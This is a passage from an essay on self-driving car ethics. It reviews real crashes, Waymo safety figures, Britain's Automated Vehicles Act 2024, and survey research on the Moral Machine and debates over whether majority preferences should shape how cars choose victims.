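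In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into this choice, asking whether the car showed appropriate caution given the time of day and the children nearby. Waymo's engineers decided how much the car should slow near a school, and the authorities set the speed limits. The NTSB's investigation was still open in September 2026.

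### No victim to choose

None of these cars had to choose between victims. In all three cases, slowing down earlier would have helped the person in front without obviously endangering anyone else. The engineers are also right about sensors, since software that alternates between classifying a person as a "vehicle" and an "unknown object" cannot identify doctors in order to favor them. But even these crude categories had moral consequences, because Uber's software treated unknown objects as stationary and so gave Herzberg less protection each time it put her in that category.

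Twohig's claim that a car never gets into such a situation describes an aim, which Uber and Cruise plainly missed. Uber also needed a rule for crashes its software couldn't prevent, and its rule was not to brake hard. People who dismissed the subject because no car would ever face the tunnel would have had no reason to examine that rule. The crashes therefore support the reply that unavoidable collisions need rules set in advance, but not the assumption that those rules must rank the people involved.

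Three well-known crashes can't show how often real dilemmas occur. Awad and colleagues thought nobody could know, but self-driving cars keep much better records than human drivers do. A company could search its logs for moments when every available path carried a serious risk to somebody, and publish the count.

### What the fleet figures compare

The latest figures come from Waymo itself. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, reports that over more than 220 million miles, Waymo's cars were in 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers on the same roads. Pedestrian injuries were 93% lower and cyclist crashes 84% lower.

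To make such a comparison, Waymo's researchers use police records and traffic counts to estimate how often human drivers crash per mile in the areas where its cars run. They compare this rate with the crashes the company must report to federal regulators. Slotkin says peer-reviewed analyses reached similar conclusions. The one he links to covered 56.7 million miles, and Waymo staff wrote most of it. Independent researchers can check part of the work because the crash reports are public, but they depend on Waymo for the mileage.

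Modest errors in the estimated human rate could not account for a 94% reduction. If the true human rate were only half of Waymo's estimate, the reduction would still be 88%. The data are much less informative about deaths. American drivers are involved in somewhat more than one death per 100 million miles, so they would have been involved in about three over the same distance, which is too few to measure a difference reliably.

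Pedestrians and cyclists both appear to be safer near a Waymo than near a human driver, although cyclists have gained less. This eases the worry that a switch to self-driving cars might reduce total harm while moving risk onto people outside them. The figures don't show whether Waymo could protect cyclists better by accepting slightly more risk for its passengers.

The human drivers in the comparison include drunk, exhausted and distracted ones. A self-driving car could crash less often than these drivers do on average and still drive worse than a careful person in some situations, such as passing a queue of cars outside a school.

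### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the higher standard. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles designed to make Britain's roads safer overall and to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That phrase comes from existing criminal law, under which people drive dangerously if their driving falls far below what a competent and careful driver would do.

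The Act also requires every authorised vehicle to have a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, that is responsible for how it drives. If the vehicle runs with nobody in charge on board, a licensed operator has duties too, such as dealing with breakdowns. A person at the wheel while an authorised car drives itself is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives, but must take over when the car gives a proper signal to do so, and remains responsible for things like insurance. Companies and their managers can commit a crime by withholding safety information or giving false information, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured.

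These rules would have made the most difference in the Cruise case. A car that drives on with a person underneath falls short of the standard, as Cruise's consultants in effect conceded, and the company's silence about the dragging could have led to a criminal investigation under the Act. The rules would have helped Vasquez little, because the immunity covers people in authorised vehicles, and an experimental car with a safety driver isn't one. She could still have been the only defendant.

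A collision in London shows why it matters who is driving. On 27 June 2026 a Waymo car hit a motorcyclist on the Old Kent Road, and many people online blamed the software. In a newsletter post about robotaxis in Britain, O'Malley (2026) reports that the specialist on board had switched to manual control while the car was stationary in traffic, then pulled out and hit the motorcycle. This account comes largely from Waymo. An investigator would want to check it against the car's log, because a difference of a few seconds in when the specialist took over would shift the blame from the specialist to the company.

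Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of it depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilot services without a safety driver from spring 2026 and aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. Until ministers settle the safety principles, engineers have to work out what "careful and competent" driving requires, such as how fast to pass a school.

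## Whether the surveys measure what people think is right

Ministers who want to know what the public expects of a careful self-driving car could survey people, as the Moral Machine's creators did about crash dilemmas. The answers would be useful only if they showed what people think is right, and a person can click on one of two pictures without having any view about how cars should behave. A considered view should stay the same when the person sees another option, imagines being elsewhere in the scene, or has longer to think. Psychologists have tested whether people's answers change under each of these conditions.

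### A third option

The Moral Machine gave visitors no way to say that a pedestrian's sex or wealth shouldn't matter. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, added that answer. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain eight questions about programming cars, one for each Moral Machine attribute except species. The samples roughly matched each country's population. About half the participants had two options, such as killing elderly people to save children or the reverse. The rest could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

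When people had only two options, 87.7% saved women over men and 96.1% saved children over elderly people. When they could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% wanted the car to treat men and women equally, and 77.3% wanted the same for children and elderly people. Most people still took a side only on the number of lives, with 60% choosing to save more.

The forced answers lean the same way as the Moral Machine's but are much more lopsided. The website's effect for gender was 0.12, which means that visitors spared the women in about 56% of comparisons. Those visitors also saw other details, such as the crossing signal. When a question mentions only gender, people have nothing else to go on, so a slight preference is enough to decide the answer. Most of Bigman and Gray's respondents seem to have used gender only as a tie-breaker, and to have stopped using it when they no longer had to choose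 between men and women.

In another survey, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. The first car's decisions depended only on the situation, such as how many people would die, while the second's also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. Almost 90% chose the first car. This is weak evidence of what people think about using age, because anyone who wanted to protect children but not executives had to reject the second car.

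Bigman and Gray also imagine a version of the Moral Machine that makes visitors choose between sparing black people and sparing white people. The results might reveal a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean people wanted cars on the road that discriminate by race. Bigman and Gray think the same reasoning applies to the features the website did include.

### The reply from the Moral Machine's creators

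In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to the wording because only the first two options mention killing, although the third could just as accurately be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had tested a less flattering version of the third option on 843 Americans, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it on the questions about gender, fitness, status and age. But on half the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than with the first wording.

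The reply also argues that visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it, because every dilemma also varied something else. If millions had done so, the age effect would have disappeared. That is true, but visitors who found the other differences just as irrelevant still had to choose one of the two outcomes.

The team's best evidence was unpublished data from the website. After the thirteen dilemmas, visitors could adjust nine sliders, such as one with a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other. The midpoint meant equal treatment. The table compares the final slider positions of 585,531 people with the share who chose equality under each of Bigman and Gray's wordings.

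| Attribute | "Treat equally" | Reworded option | Most common slider position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 97.9% | 92.6% | Equal |
| Fitness | Most common answer | 88.8% | Equal |
| Social status | Most common answer | 84.7% | Equal |
| Age | 77.3% | 61.1% | Favours the young |
| Crossing legally | Most common answer | At most 46.9% | Favours legal crossers |
| Number of lives | 39.7% | 17.9% | Favours more lives |

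The website set each slider's starting position according to the visitor's own choices, rather than in the middle. In *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) suspect that people were reluctant to contradict what they had just done. Only about a third of these visitors moved the least-used slider. But the starting position can't have had an overwhelming influence, because visitors whose choices had favoured executives over homeless people mostly set the status slider to equal.

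The two teams agree on more than their exchange suggests. Neither team found that people, when asked openly, want cars to consider gender, fitness or social status. Awad and colleagues accept that visitors' choices about status may reflect a bias the visitors would not want a car to act on. Both teams found support for saving more lives. The teams disagree about age, and Bigman and Gray's respondents were almost evenly divided about people who cross illegally.

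Paulo and colleagues add that respondents may have understood equal treatment in different ways. It could mean a car that ignores age and stays in its lane, or a car that picks at random. A car that picked at random between one person and five would kill the five half the time, yet only 0.3% of Bigman and Gray's respondents preferred saving fewer people to saving more. Some of the 39.7% who chose equal treatment on that question may have meant only that every life has equal worth, which a car could respect while saving the larger group.

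### Passenger, pedestrian or onlooker

The 2015 surveys found that people were more willing to approve of self-sacrificing cars than to buy one. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) tested whether imagining oneself in a different place in the scene is enough to change the answer. They ran seven studies with pictures adapted from the Moral Machine and collected more than 12,000 decisions. Most of these came from just 128 people in a Danish laboratory, who made 84 decisions each, or 10,752 in total. Each participant in the six online studies made one.

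In the first study, a car had to kill either its passenger or a pedestrian. Most of the 609 Americans in the analysis spared the pedestrian. Among those who imagined being the passenger, 32.4% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 22.8% of those who imagined being the pedestrian and 30.7% of observers. The gap was bigger in the Danish study. With up to a minute to decide, participants sacrificed the pedestrians in 57.9% of dilemmas when they imagined being a passenger and 43.1% when they imagined being a pedestrian. The same people gave both sets of answers, so the gap can't come from differences between groups.

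In an online study of 302 people, participants' choices depended on where the car's passenger sat. Among those who imagined being the passenger, 18.4% sacrificed the pedestrian when the passenger sat in the left front seat, compared with 44.9% when the passenger sat in the back. Both pictures showed a self-driving car with no visible steering wheel. The researchers think participants partly blamed whoever was sitting where a driver would sit. Few people would defend blaming a passenger for their choice of seat as a moral principle if somebody pointed it out to them.

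In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) examined how much self-protection influences people's judgments. They ran four experiments with 1,390 people in Germany, two with mostly young students and two with members of a research panel. Each participant took one role and judged up to 16 scenes in which one person could die to save one, two, five or ten others. People in the pedestrian's role were always the most willing to sacrifice the passengers, and people in the passenger's role the least. The overall difference between these two groups was small to medium by the usual statistical standards.

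The difference mostly persisted when more lives were at stake, but it no longer determined what the majority wanted. In the panel experiment that varied the number of pedestrians, most "passengers" thought the car should sacrifice them to save two or more pedestrians. Observers tended to favor the larger group. They answered more like pedestrians when there were several pedestrians, and in one of the two experiments with several passengers, they answered almost exactly like passengers.

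People might claim to be unselfish because it looks good, so a fifth experiment asked 1,380 panel members to imagine being a lone pedestrian in front of a car with five passengers. A third of them said directly whether the car should sacrifice the five. The others saw that statement next to a second one about their birthday, such as "I was born in November or December". They reported only whether they agreed with exactly one of the statements, or else with both or neither. Nobody could work out an individual's opinion from this. But about 15.8% of Germans are born in those two months, which allowed the researchers to calculate the share π who wanted the car to sacrifice the passengers from the share λ who answered "both or neither":

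$$\lambda = 0.158\,\pi + 0.842\,(1-\pi)$$

If 40% wanted the car to sacrifice the five, for instance, about 57% would answer "both or neither". The indirect method gave an estimate of 40.1%, compared with 41.0% when the researchers asked directly. So people who said they were willing to die for five strangers were not just trying to look virtuous, at least in a survey.

Awad and colleagues had worried that a wish to look good could also affect answers about equal treatment. The German experiment didn't test this, but its method could. Mayer and colleagues report that the method has uncovered more prejudice against women leaders than direct questions do. Some people who say a car should ignore gender may therefore privately disagree.

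### Five seconds or thirty

In four of their online studies, Frank and colleagues also varied the time limit. In the first, 21.5% of people with five seconds to answer chose to sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those with thirty seconds. In a later study with two passengers in the car, some participants imagined being the pedestrian, and 4.3% of those who were hurried chose to sacrifice themselves, compared with 60% of those who weren't. That study averaged fewer than fifty people per group, so the exact figures are unreliable.

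The analysis also exaggerates the effect of time. The survey software could not enforce the limits, so the researchers excluded people in the hurried group who took more than seven seconds and people in the other group who took less. This removed almost a quarter of the first sample. The remaining groups differed in how quickly their members tend to answer, as well as in how much time they had. In the Danish laboratory, the software enforced the limit, and the researchers excluded nobody. The effect there was smaller but still clear. Observers sacrificed the pedestrians in 38.8% of dilemmas when hurried and 49.6% when not.

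These results support the Moral Machine's creators in preferring unhurried answers to reflexive ones, but they don't show that thirty seconds is enough. Nobody in these studies heard an argument for the other side or had to defend a choice.

### Human drivers and virtual roads

People may also hold machines to a different standard from humans, but Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, found no significant difference in any of the three types of dilemma they tested. They showed 184 people the dilemmas in virtual reality, with either a human driver or a self-driving car. Participants watched both possible outcomes and chose the more acceptable one.

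A second study showed 368 people simple online animations and varied the number of lives in danger. Participants again judged humans and machines similarly, but they were somewhat more in favour of machines minimising harm. From every viewpoint, support for a self-driving car swerving into one pedestrian rose sharply once two people were in its path. When the driver was human, participants who imagined standing in the path showed this rise only once there were three. This difference depends on a complicated combination of viewpoint, number of people and type of driver, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

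The virtual-reality participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. When the car could avoid two pedestrians by veering towards a parked van, the researchers' model estimated a 99% probability that participants would prefer to veer, and their average confidence was 67. When the car could avoid them only by veering towards a cliff, the probability fell to 53% and average confidence to 44. Observers choosing between a group with children and a larger group of adults had an average confidence of about 36, whichever group they chose. The Moral Machine would have recorded all these choices as equally definite.

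In other studies, participants had to steer a car in virtual reality. According to Kallioinen and colleagues, Sütfeld and colleagues (2017) found that a value-of-life model fitted drivers' behaviour well. Such a model assigns a value to each kind of potential victim and predicts that the driver will spare the one with the higher value. Drivers valued people above animals and younger people above older ones. Faulhaber and colleagues (2019) found that drivers mostly chose to endanger fewer lives, even at the expense of their own. They became more willing to sacrifice themselves as the number of people they could save rose from one to five, after which their willingness levelled off.

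These results broadly match the Moral Machine's, which makes it less likely that its main patterns come from using cartoons. However, Luzuriaga and colleagues found that people programming a self-driving car were more willing to endanger its occupants than people driving in a simulator. A more serious limitation is that virtual reality makes the victims more vivid but usually keeps the forced choice. Someone who has to steer into either a child or an old man has no more opportunity to say that age shouldn't matter than someone who clicks on a picture.

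### The driver, the deed and the outcome

Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, studied ordinary driving rather than dilemmas in which someone must die. They used the Agent, Deed, Consequence model, according to which people judge an action by the character of the person acting, whether the action follows the rules, and its outcome. These three parts correspond to virtue ethics, duty-based ethics and consequentialism.

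In one story, a mother is hurrying to get her child to school when the traffic light turns yellow. She is either caring or abusive. She either stops or speeds up to beat the red light, and then either arrives on time or has a minor collision that makes the child miss school. With these eight versions, the researchers can measure the effects of her character, her action and the outcome separately.

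They first tested two such stories on 457 professional ethicists, who either read them or watched them as animated videos. The ethicists rated from 1 to 10 how acceptable the driver's conduct was. The table shows how many points each good feature added compared with its bad counterpart.

| Comparison | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Good driver rather than bad | +1.06 | +3.72 |
| Obeying the rule rather than breaking it | −1.37 | +1.66 |
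| No collision rather than a collision | +1.97 | +0.13 |

Ethicists who watched the videos preferred drivers who obeyed the rule, while those who read the same stories preferred drivers who broke it. A survey that used only one format would have found a clear preference without showing that it depended on the format. Cecchini and colleagues have no convincing explanation. They had not expected the reversal, since an earlier study with the same texts and similar participants had also found an effect of rule-keeping. One possibility they suggest is that readers saw the violations as minor or justified by the circumstances.

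In a second study, 146 students watched similar scenes on a 360-degree screen. All three parts now had the expected effect on the students' personal ratings. Character had the largest effect, at 3.27 points, compared with 0.88 for the rule and 0.73 for the outcome. The videos may have exaggerated the importance of character, because they opened with striking scenes of cruelty, such as a parent mistreating a child.

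The drivers in all these stories were human. A self-driving car doesn't have a character in the same sense, though the researchers suggest people might see something like one in how aggressively it accelerates or how readily it gives way. That guess is reasonable, but they have not tested it.

The ethicists' preferred theories made no detectable difference. Those who favoured consequentialism, for example, were not noticeably more influenced by the collision than the others. Cecchini and colleagues see this as a sign that ethicists with different theories could agree on how cars should behave. However, it is easier to agree about a missed school morning than about a death, and groups can have similar averages even if their members disagree widely.

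### Who answers, and what the question leaves out

The Moral Machine's visitors were mostly young, male and educated, but later studies suggest that this is not the main problem with the results. Bigman and Gray surveyed samples chosen to resemble the British and American populations, and respondents given two options leaned in the same directions as the website's visitors. These samples were also imperfect, since Americans over 58 were under-represented and the researchers excluded 647 people who failed attention checks. Mayer and colleagues found much the same pattern in students, whose average age was about 24, and in panel members, whose average age was nearly 50.

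These checks come mostly from a few rich Western countries, so they do little to confirm the regional differences the Moral Machine found. They also can't recover the opinions of people who think it is wrong to rank the victims, because those people are likely to close the page without recording their view.

Frank and colleagues also raise a concern about participants who drive. Almost nine in ten participants in their first study had a driving licence, and most used cars often. Across the online studies, observers answered much like people who had imagined being passengers. A survey that assigns participants no role may therefore give too little weight to pedestrians' perspective, even if its sample is demographically representative.

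Paulo and colleagues also discuss the more general complaint that crash dilemmas are too unrealistic for us to learn anything from them. People develop their moral intuitions in ordinary life, where they seldom know outcomes for certain, and those intuitions may be unreliable in dilemmas where it is certain who will die. The usual defence of trolley cases is that the contrast between two cases matters more than the verdict on either. Paulo and colleagues think this defence could also cover the Moral Machine, perhaps with small changes to its design, because visitors judged a series of dilemmas. They point out that anyone who rejects the defence would also have to give up most other thought experiments in ethics.

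That is a fair answer to the objection that the cases are unrealistic, but it doesn't address the missing option. If both cases in a pair force people to choose a victim, comparing them shows which feature affects people's choices, but not whether they think that feature should count.

### Which preferences hold up

The preference for saving more lives holds up best. It shrinks when people can choose equal treatment, but most people still hold it, and it appears in every role and in virtual reality. The preference for humans over animals probably holds up, since the sliders and the driving studies support it, although Bigman and Gray didn't test it. The preferences for women, fit people and executives don't hold up as views about how to program a car. Whether people favour the passenger or the pedestrian depends heavily on where they imagine themselves and how badly the passenger would be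 hurt.

The evidence about children is mixed. When Frank and colleagues replaced one of two adult passengers with a child, their online participants were no more likely to protect the people in the car. In the Danish laboratory, a child among the passengers multiplied the odds of sacrificing the pedestrians by 1.5, which would turn a 50% chance into 60%. Kallioinen and colleagues' participants mostly preferred to endanger a group of adults rather than a smaller group that included children. Even when offered the reworded equality option, 38.8% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to save the young. Many people evidently give children some extra weight, but whether most would want cars programmed to do the same depends on how researchers ask.

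An unclear picture can easily mislead survey participants. In one of Frank and colleagues' online studies, participants were less likely to sacrifice a pedestrian who crossed on red than one who crossed legally. The researchers later realised that the red light in their drawing might have seemed to apply to the car. With a clearer drawing in the laboratory, crossing on red multiplied the odds of being sacrificed by 3.63, which would raise a 50% chance to 78%. But Bigman and Gray found that only 53.1% of participants supported programming cars to favour people who obey the law.

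A better study could settle much of this by following representative samples of people from several countries over several weeks. It would randomly assign each person a different third option: telling the car to ignore age, choose by lot, or brake in its lane. Participants would record how confident they were, hear the best arguments on each side, and answer again without knowing whether they would be the passenger or the pedestrian. Mayer and colleagues cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which this kind of reasoning made people more willing to save the larger number in a later dilemma. Questions about gender and status should also use the birthday method, in case people are hiding their prejudices.

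If most people still wanted cars to protect children after hearing the arguments and being offered another option, the preference would be hard to dismiss as a product of the website's design. If either one reduced support, visitors' choices about age would look like their choices about gender, a way to break a tie that the website had forced on them.

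## Whether majority preferences should decide

Suppose somebody ran such a study and most people still wanted cars to spare a child rather than an adult after hearing the arguments against that preference. A government that trusted the result would still have to decide whether and how to act on it.

A government could turn a majority preference into a rule that every car must follow. It could instead ask a commission to weigh the preference against moral principles and people's rights. Or it could use the preference only to predict how the public will react, so that ministers know which decisions they will have to explain.

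Awad and colleagues mostly defend the data as advice and as a forecast, but Noothigattu and colleagues built a procedure in which people's choices determine what the car does. Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, cite that procedure against the claim that the project was only meant to start a conversation. They quote the team's description of a system that "arguably, can make credible decisions on ethical dilemmas".

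### Permission from a million strangers

In *The Immoral Machine* (2020), the bioethicist John Harris attacks using the data to set rules for cars and accuses the researchers of misunderstanding both morality and law. In his view, they find out what the public prefers, present it as popular agreement, and then treat that agreement as a licence to program cars to spare some people and condemn others. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, quote him as calling the idea of deciding this by preference "outrageous in the extreme".

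The argument is weak where it moves from majority agreement to permission. A pedestrian hasn't consented to being hit because a million strangers chose to have someone like her hit, and a court wouldn't acquit a driver because a poll approved of his choice of victim. Awad and colleagues can reply that they never claimed agreement gives permission. Harris also calls the experiment "useless", which goes too far, because a government that bans distinctions by age, as Germany did, has good reason to find out how many of its citizens will object.

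A defender of majority rule could drop the talk of permission and argue that a large group is simply more likely to be right. The French mathematician Condorcet proved a version of this in the eighteenth century. Suppose an odd number of people, n, vote on a question with one correct answer, and each independently has a probability p of getting it right. The majority is then right with probability

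$$P=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each voter has a 51% chance of being right, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74% of the time, and a majority of a million is almost always right. But if each voter's chance is 49%, a majority of 1,001 is right only about 26% of the time, and a majority of a million is almost always wrong. So the Moral Machine's enormous sample is reassuring only if we already have grounds to think the typical visitor judges better than a coin toss. Savulescu and colleagues point out that large majorities used to hold views about women, race and heretics that we now regard as prejudice.

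The website's designers faced this problem before collecting any responses. Lazar and Klein (2018), in *Why we need more than just data to create ethical driverless cars*, think the designers were right not to ask about race or nationality. The public might well have had preferences about both, since smaller studies with trolley cases have found that many people favour their compatriots. The designers decided that such preferences should be left out of the survey, and they couldn't have used a survey to decide that.

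### Rights against the majority

In *Programming Away Human Rights and Responsibilities?* (2020), Mrinalini Kochupillai, Christoph Lütge and Franziska Poszler accept that the Moral Machine produced a philosophically useful collection of intuitions. But they argue that cars that ranked people by personal features would breach human rights law and violate human dignity, however many people approved. They do not oppose putting ethics into software in general, since Poszler also worked on the Munich planner.

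Rights exist partly to protect people from majorities, so a bigger majority doesn't weaken this objection. It applies most clearly to preferences based on sex or wealth. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights grants its rights, including the right to life, without distinction on either ground. Its list doesn't mention age, although it ends with the catch-all "other status", and many legal systems give children special protection. A rule that favoured children is therefore harder to condemn on human rights grounds alone, even though rule 9 of the German code forbids it. Unless one shares the German court's view of dignity, the objection also has little force against saving the larger group, because a car can count people without ranking them.

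### Jaques's car park

In a real crash, a driver might hit an older person to spare a child, and few people would blame her. Jaques argues in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that we can learn very little from this about what to program, because "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy." A policy applies to everyone at once, so people should judge it by the world it would create.

Her main example is a supermarket car park in which every car always spares a child at the expense of an older person. Children dart about, knowing that the cars will avoid them, and the cars swerve into older people instead. Older people can no longer shop there safely, so they lose access to a public place they have as much right to use as anyone else, even though each swerve might have seemed defensible on its own.

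Jaques exaggerates the danger. Cars in a car park usually move slowly enough to stop, so very few would have to choose whom to hit, and an older shopper would be far from "almost certain to be run over". Her point is more convincing for a whole country. Suppose that 1,000 times a year, a car has to hit either a younger or an older person. If human drivers chose as the Moral Machine's visitors did, they would hit the older person about 745 times and the younger one about 255 times. Cars programmed with the majority's choice would hit the older person all 1,000 times, because the programming turns a three-to-one preference into a rule without exceptions.

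She applies the same test to pedestrians. If cars swerve onto the sidewalk to avoid people in the road, the road becomes the safer place to walk. If cars protect only people who cross legally, she thinks the policy amounts to a death penalty for jaywalking, and in parts of Manhattan the traffic is so dense that people who never jaywalk might never get across. Someone who favours the legal crosser could answer that the car isn't punishing anybody, and that when it must hit one of two people, ignoring who broke the rules makes the careful person share a danger the other created.

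Jaques would rather redesign the street. A city could add crosswalks where people need them, clear the sightlines around them, and put up guardrails elsewhere. For the few cases that remain, she suggests the fairest rule might involve chance, but she doesn't say whether a group of five should get better odds than one person.

She also argues against sparing people for their social value. In a case she adapts from the philosopher James Lenman, a car spares a kind young doctor, who later saves the life of a man who becomes a second Hitler. Nobody can trace all the consequences of a person's life, so a majority that voted to protect doctors would be judging people by their occupation rather than their actual value to society.

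This argument applies whether a commission treats the Moral Machine's data as a rule or only as advice, because respondents were asked the wrong question. Researchers could ask a better one. Bigman and Gray came closer when they asked people which of two cars they would allow on the road, and Jaques herself wonders whether somebody could build an equally entertaining game about policies.

### Reasons that a click doesn't give

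Lazar and Klein argue that how to handle moral disagreement is itself a moral question, and that the best answer so far is democratic participation, in which people debate and justify their positions to one another. A survey records what people chose but not why. Lazar and Klein ask readers to imagine a driver who defends what she did in an accident by saying that it matched other people's views. The victim's family would want to know why she thought it was right.

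The Moral Machine's visitors saw no arguments and had no later chance to hold anyone to account. Voters in an election aren't asked for their reasons either, but a campaign comes before the vote, the winners have to defend their decisions in public, and voters can remove them at the next election.

The clicks also don't measure how much worse a respondent considers one death than another, which a legislator would need to know. Lazar and Klein imagine a car that must choose between a 10% chance of killing a child and a 50% chance of killing a pensioner. If the child's death is v times as bad as the pensioner's, the expected harm is 0.1v for endangering the child and 0.5 for endangering the pensioner, so the car should endanger the pensioner only if v is greater than 5. Someone who would always spare the child when the car is certain to kill one or the other might put v at 1.1 or at 20.

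Surveys can still have some value as advice. Lazar and Klein call the study unprecedented in scope and sophistication, and they credit its authors with warning against using the results as a simple guide. But they object that a government can't rely on surveys alone.

### Why not leave it to the experts?

Savulescu and colleagues take Harris to be saying that policymakers should follow moral theory instead of preferences, and they reply that theorists disagree too. Utilitarians and duty-based philosophers can differ over the standard trolley case, and a strict egalitarian should presumably toss a coin, which gives all six people a 50% chance of survival. These theories rest partly on philosophers' intuitions, which, much like other people's, change with the wording of a question. A minister could also choose an expert who already agreed with him.

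They add that in a democracy, public support for a policy is a reason in its favour, though other reasons can outweigh it. Paulo and colleagues likewise conclude that public preferences should count in the ethics of self-driving cars, despite the Moral Machine's limits as a method.

*From public preferences to ethical policy* (Savulescu, Kahane and Gyngell, 2019) had already proposed a compromise, which the 2021 paper develops under the name collective reflective equilibrium. It adapts Rawls's method, in which a person adjusts her judgments about particular cases and her general principles until they fit together. In the collective version, the public supplies the judgments about cases.

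Researchers first discard answers that depend on wording, mood or the order of questions, and check whether the respondents resemble the population and whether people act as they say they would. Where possible, citizens' juries then discuss the issue. Finally, policymakers and specialists compare each remaining preference with several moral theories. They reject a preference that conflicts with most reasonable theories, even if nearly everyone holds it. A preference that several theories support has a strong claim to shape policy.

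The table shows how Savulescu and colleagues applied this to three preferences from the Moral Machine and to one about disability from a separate study.

| Preference | Kantian ethics | Utilitarianism | Contractualism (choice behind the veil) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving more people | Against, on a strict reading | For | For | Accept |
| Sparing women over men | Against | Against | Against | Reject |
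| Sparing the young | Against | For | For, if the age gap is large | Deliberate further |
| Sparing people without disabilities | Against | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Only for very severe disability | Deliberate further |

The condition about large age gaps comes from a study of who should get scarce intensive care. Participants favoured the patient who would live much longer, but tended to toss a coin when one patient would live to 40 and the other to 41. Only two of the 109 participants wanted to toss a coin between saving one life and saving five.

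The method works well in clear cases. It explains why a government may ignore a preference for saving women without ignoring the public altogether, which neither a poll nor Harris's position can do. In harder cases, much depends on which theories are included. Savulescu and colleagues assume that a person behind the veil would save the larger group to improve her own odds. Leben started from the same veil and arrived at maximin, which takes no account of numbers. If his version replaced theirs, two of the three theories would give no weight to numbers, and policymakers following the method would reject the preference for saving more people, one of the most widely shared in the survey.

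The screening was also too lenient. The team judged the Moral Machine data robust because demographic differences were small and because visitors gave similar answers whether they relied on pictures or text. Neither check could detect the effect of leaving out an option to treat people equally. This didn't matter for the preference based on sex, which every theory rejects anyway, but it might matter for the one based on age.

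In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Savulescu concedes that it is "not exactly clear" how to decide whether a theory or a widespread intuition should give way when the two conflict. Collective reflective equilibrium still has an advantage over a simple vote, because deliberators have to state their reasons and others can challenge them. In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu make a similar case against referendums in health care, which often produce a coarse result that hides the voters' reasoning.

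### A forecast that might cause what it predicts

Expected public resistance is not by itself a reason for a government to give in, though ignoring the public can backfire, as the Moral Machine's creators warned. If a survey found that buyers wanted cars to spare locals over tourists, a sensible minister would refuse and prepare for complaints.

Furey and Hill think the Moral Machine helped to create the resistance its authors worry about. Bonnefon and colleagues had found that people approve of cars that minimise casualties but don't want to buy them. Furey and Hill say this conflict isn't real, because ordinary morality doesn't simply maximise the number of survivors. Most people think it's wrong to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five others. Most also think a parent may refuse to divert a trolley towards her own four children to save five strangers. And it seems immoral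 for a car to aim at somebody because she is wearing a seatbelt, just as it does to aim at a motorcyclist because he is wearing a helmet.

Furey and Hill argue that a car that gives some priority to its own passengers can be both moral and popular. In their view, the Moral Machine website showed people only cases in which saving the most lives looks right, so people wrongly concluded that they had to choose between a moral car and one that protects their family. Furey and Hill fear that this mistake will delay the adoption of self-driving cars and lead to more deaths.

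The timing is evidence against the stronger form of this claim. Bonnefon and colleagues found the conflict in 2015, the year before the website opened. They still found it when they asked people to imagine a relative in the car, which is close to the case of the parent. Furey and Hill offer no measurement of public resistance. They mention that the project was a top Google result on the ethics of self-driving cars, but that only shows that it drew attention. The project's own surveys found no sign that such talk frightens people. A fair test would randomly assign people to play the game or to read about ordinary crashes, then ask both groups whether they would ride in a self-driving car.

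In *Rejecting acceptance*, which draws on two large British public dialogues, Jack Stilgoe and Tom Cohen criticise officials who forecast that greater awareness will lead to acceptance and then to adoption. That forecast treats people as future users of a finished product, when as citizens they might want a say in what the product is.

### Asking people in a room

Several organisations have tried to give people that say. Missions Publiques' *Citizens' debate on driverless vehicles* describes an exercise in June 2019 with nearly 700 people in Singapore, Europe and North America. According to Missions Publiques (2019), participants in its debates spend a full day in six working sessions, with information material and four videos. The Joint Research Centre's *A participatory journey about Connected and Automated Vehicles promises* covers the European Commission's own consultations, where people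 tended to talk about the environment, accessibility and what makes a city pleasant to live in, and also worried about jobs.

Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, analysed 1,502 online survey responses about a self-driving bus, then held two three-hour workshops in London with 15 people in all. Survey participants rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 0 to 10. They mostly agreed that the bus shouldn't break traffic rules to avoid holding up traffic (an average of 7.7), but also that it should break them to avoid a collision, for example by crossing a double white line to miss a pedestrian (7.3). The workshop participants strongly favoured a bus that always obeys the rules.

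Fifteen volunteers are too few to show that the discussion caused this difference, and the researchers suspect that some people understood the scenarios differently. Agreement on principles also didn't always extend to specific cases. Reed and colleagues report broad support for protecting all road users equally, but when they asked whether the bus should put its passengers first in an unavoidable collision with another vehicle, the average response was 5.2, and a quarter of respondents chose the exact midpoint.

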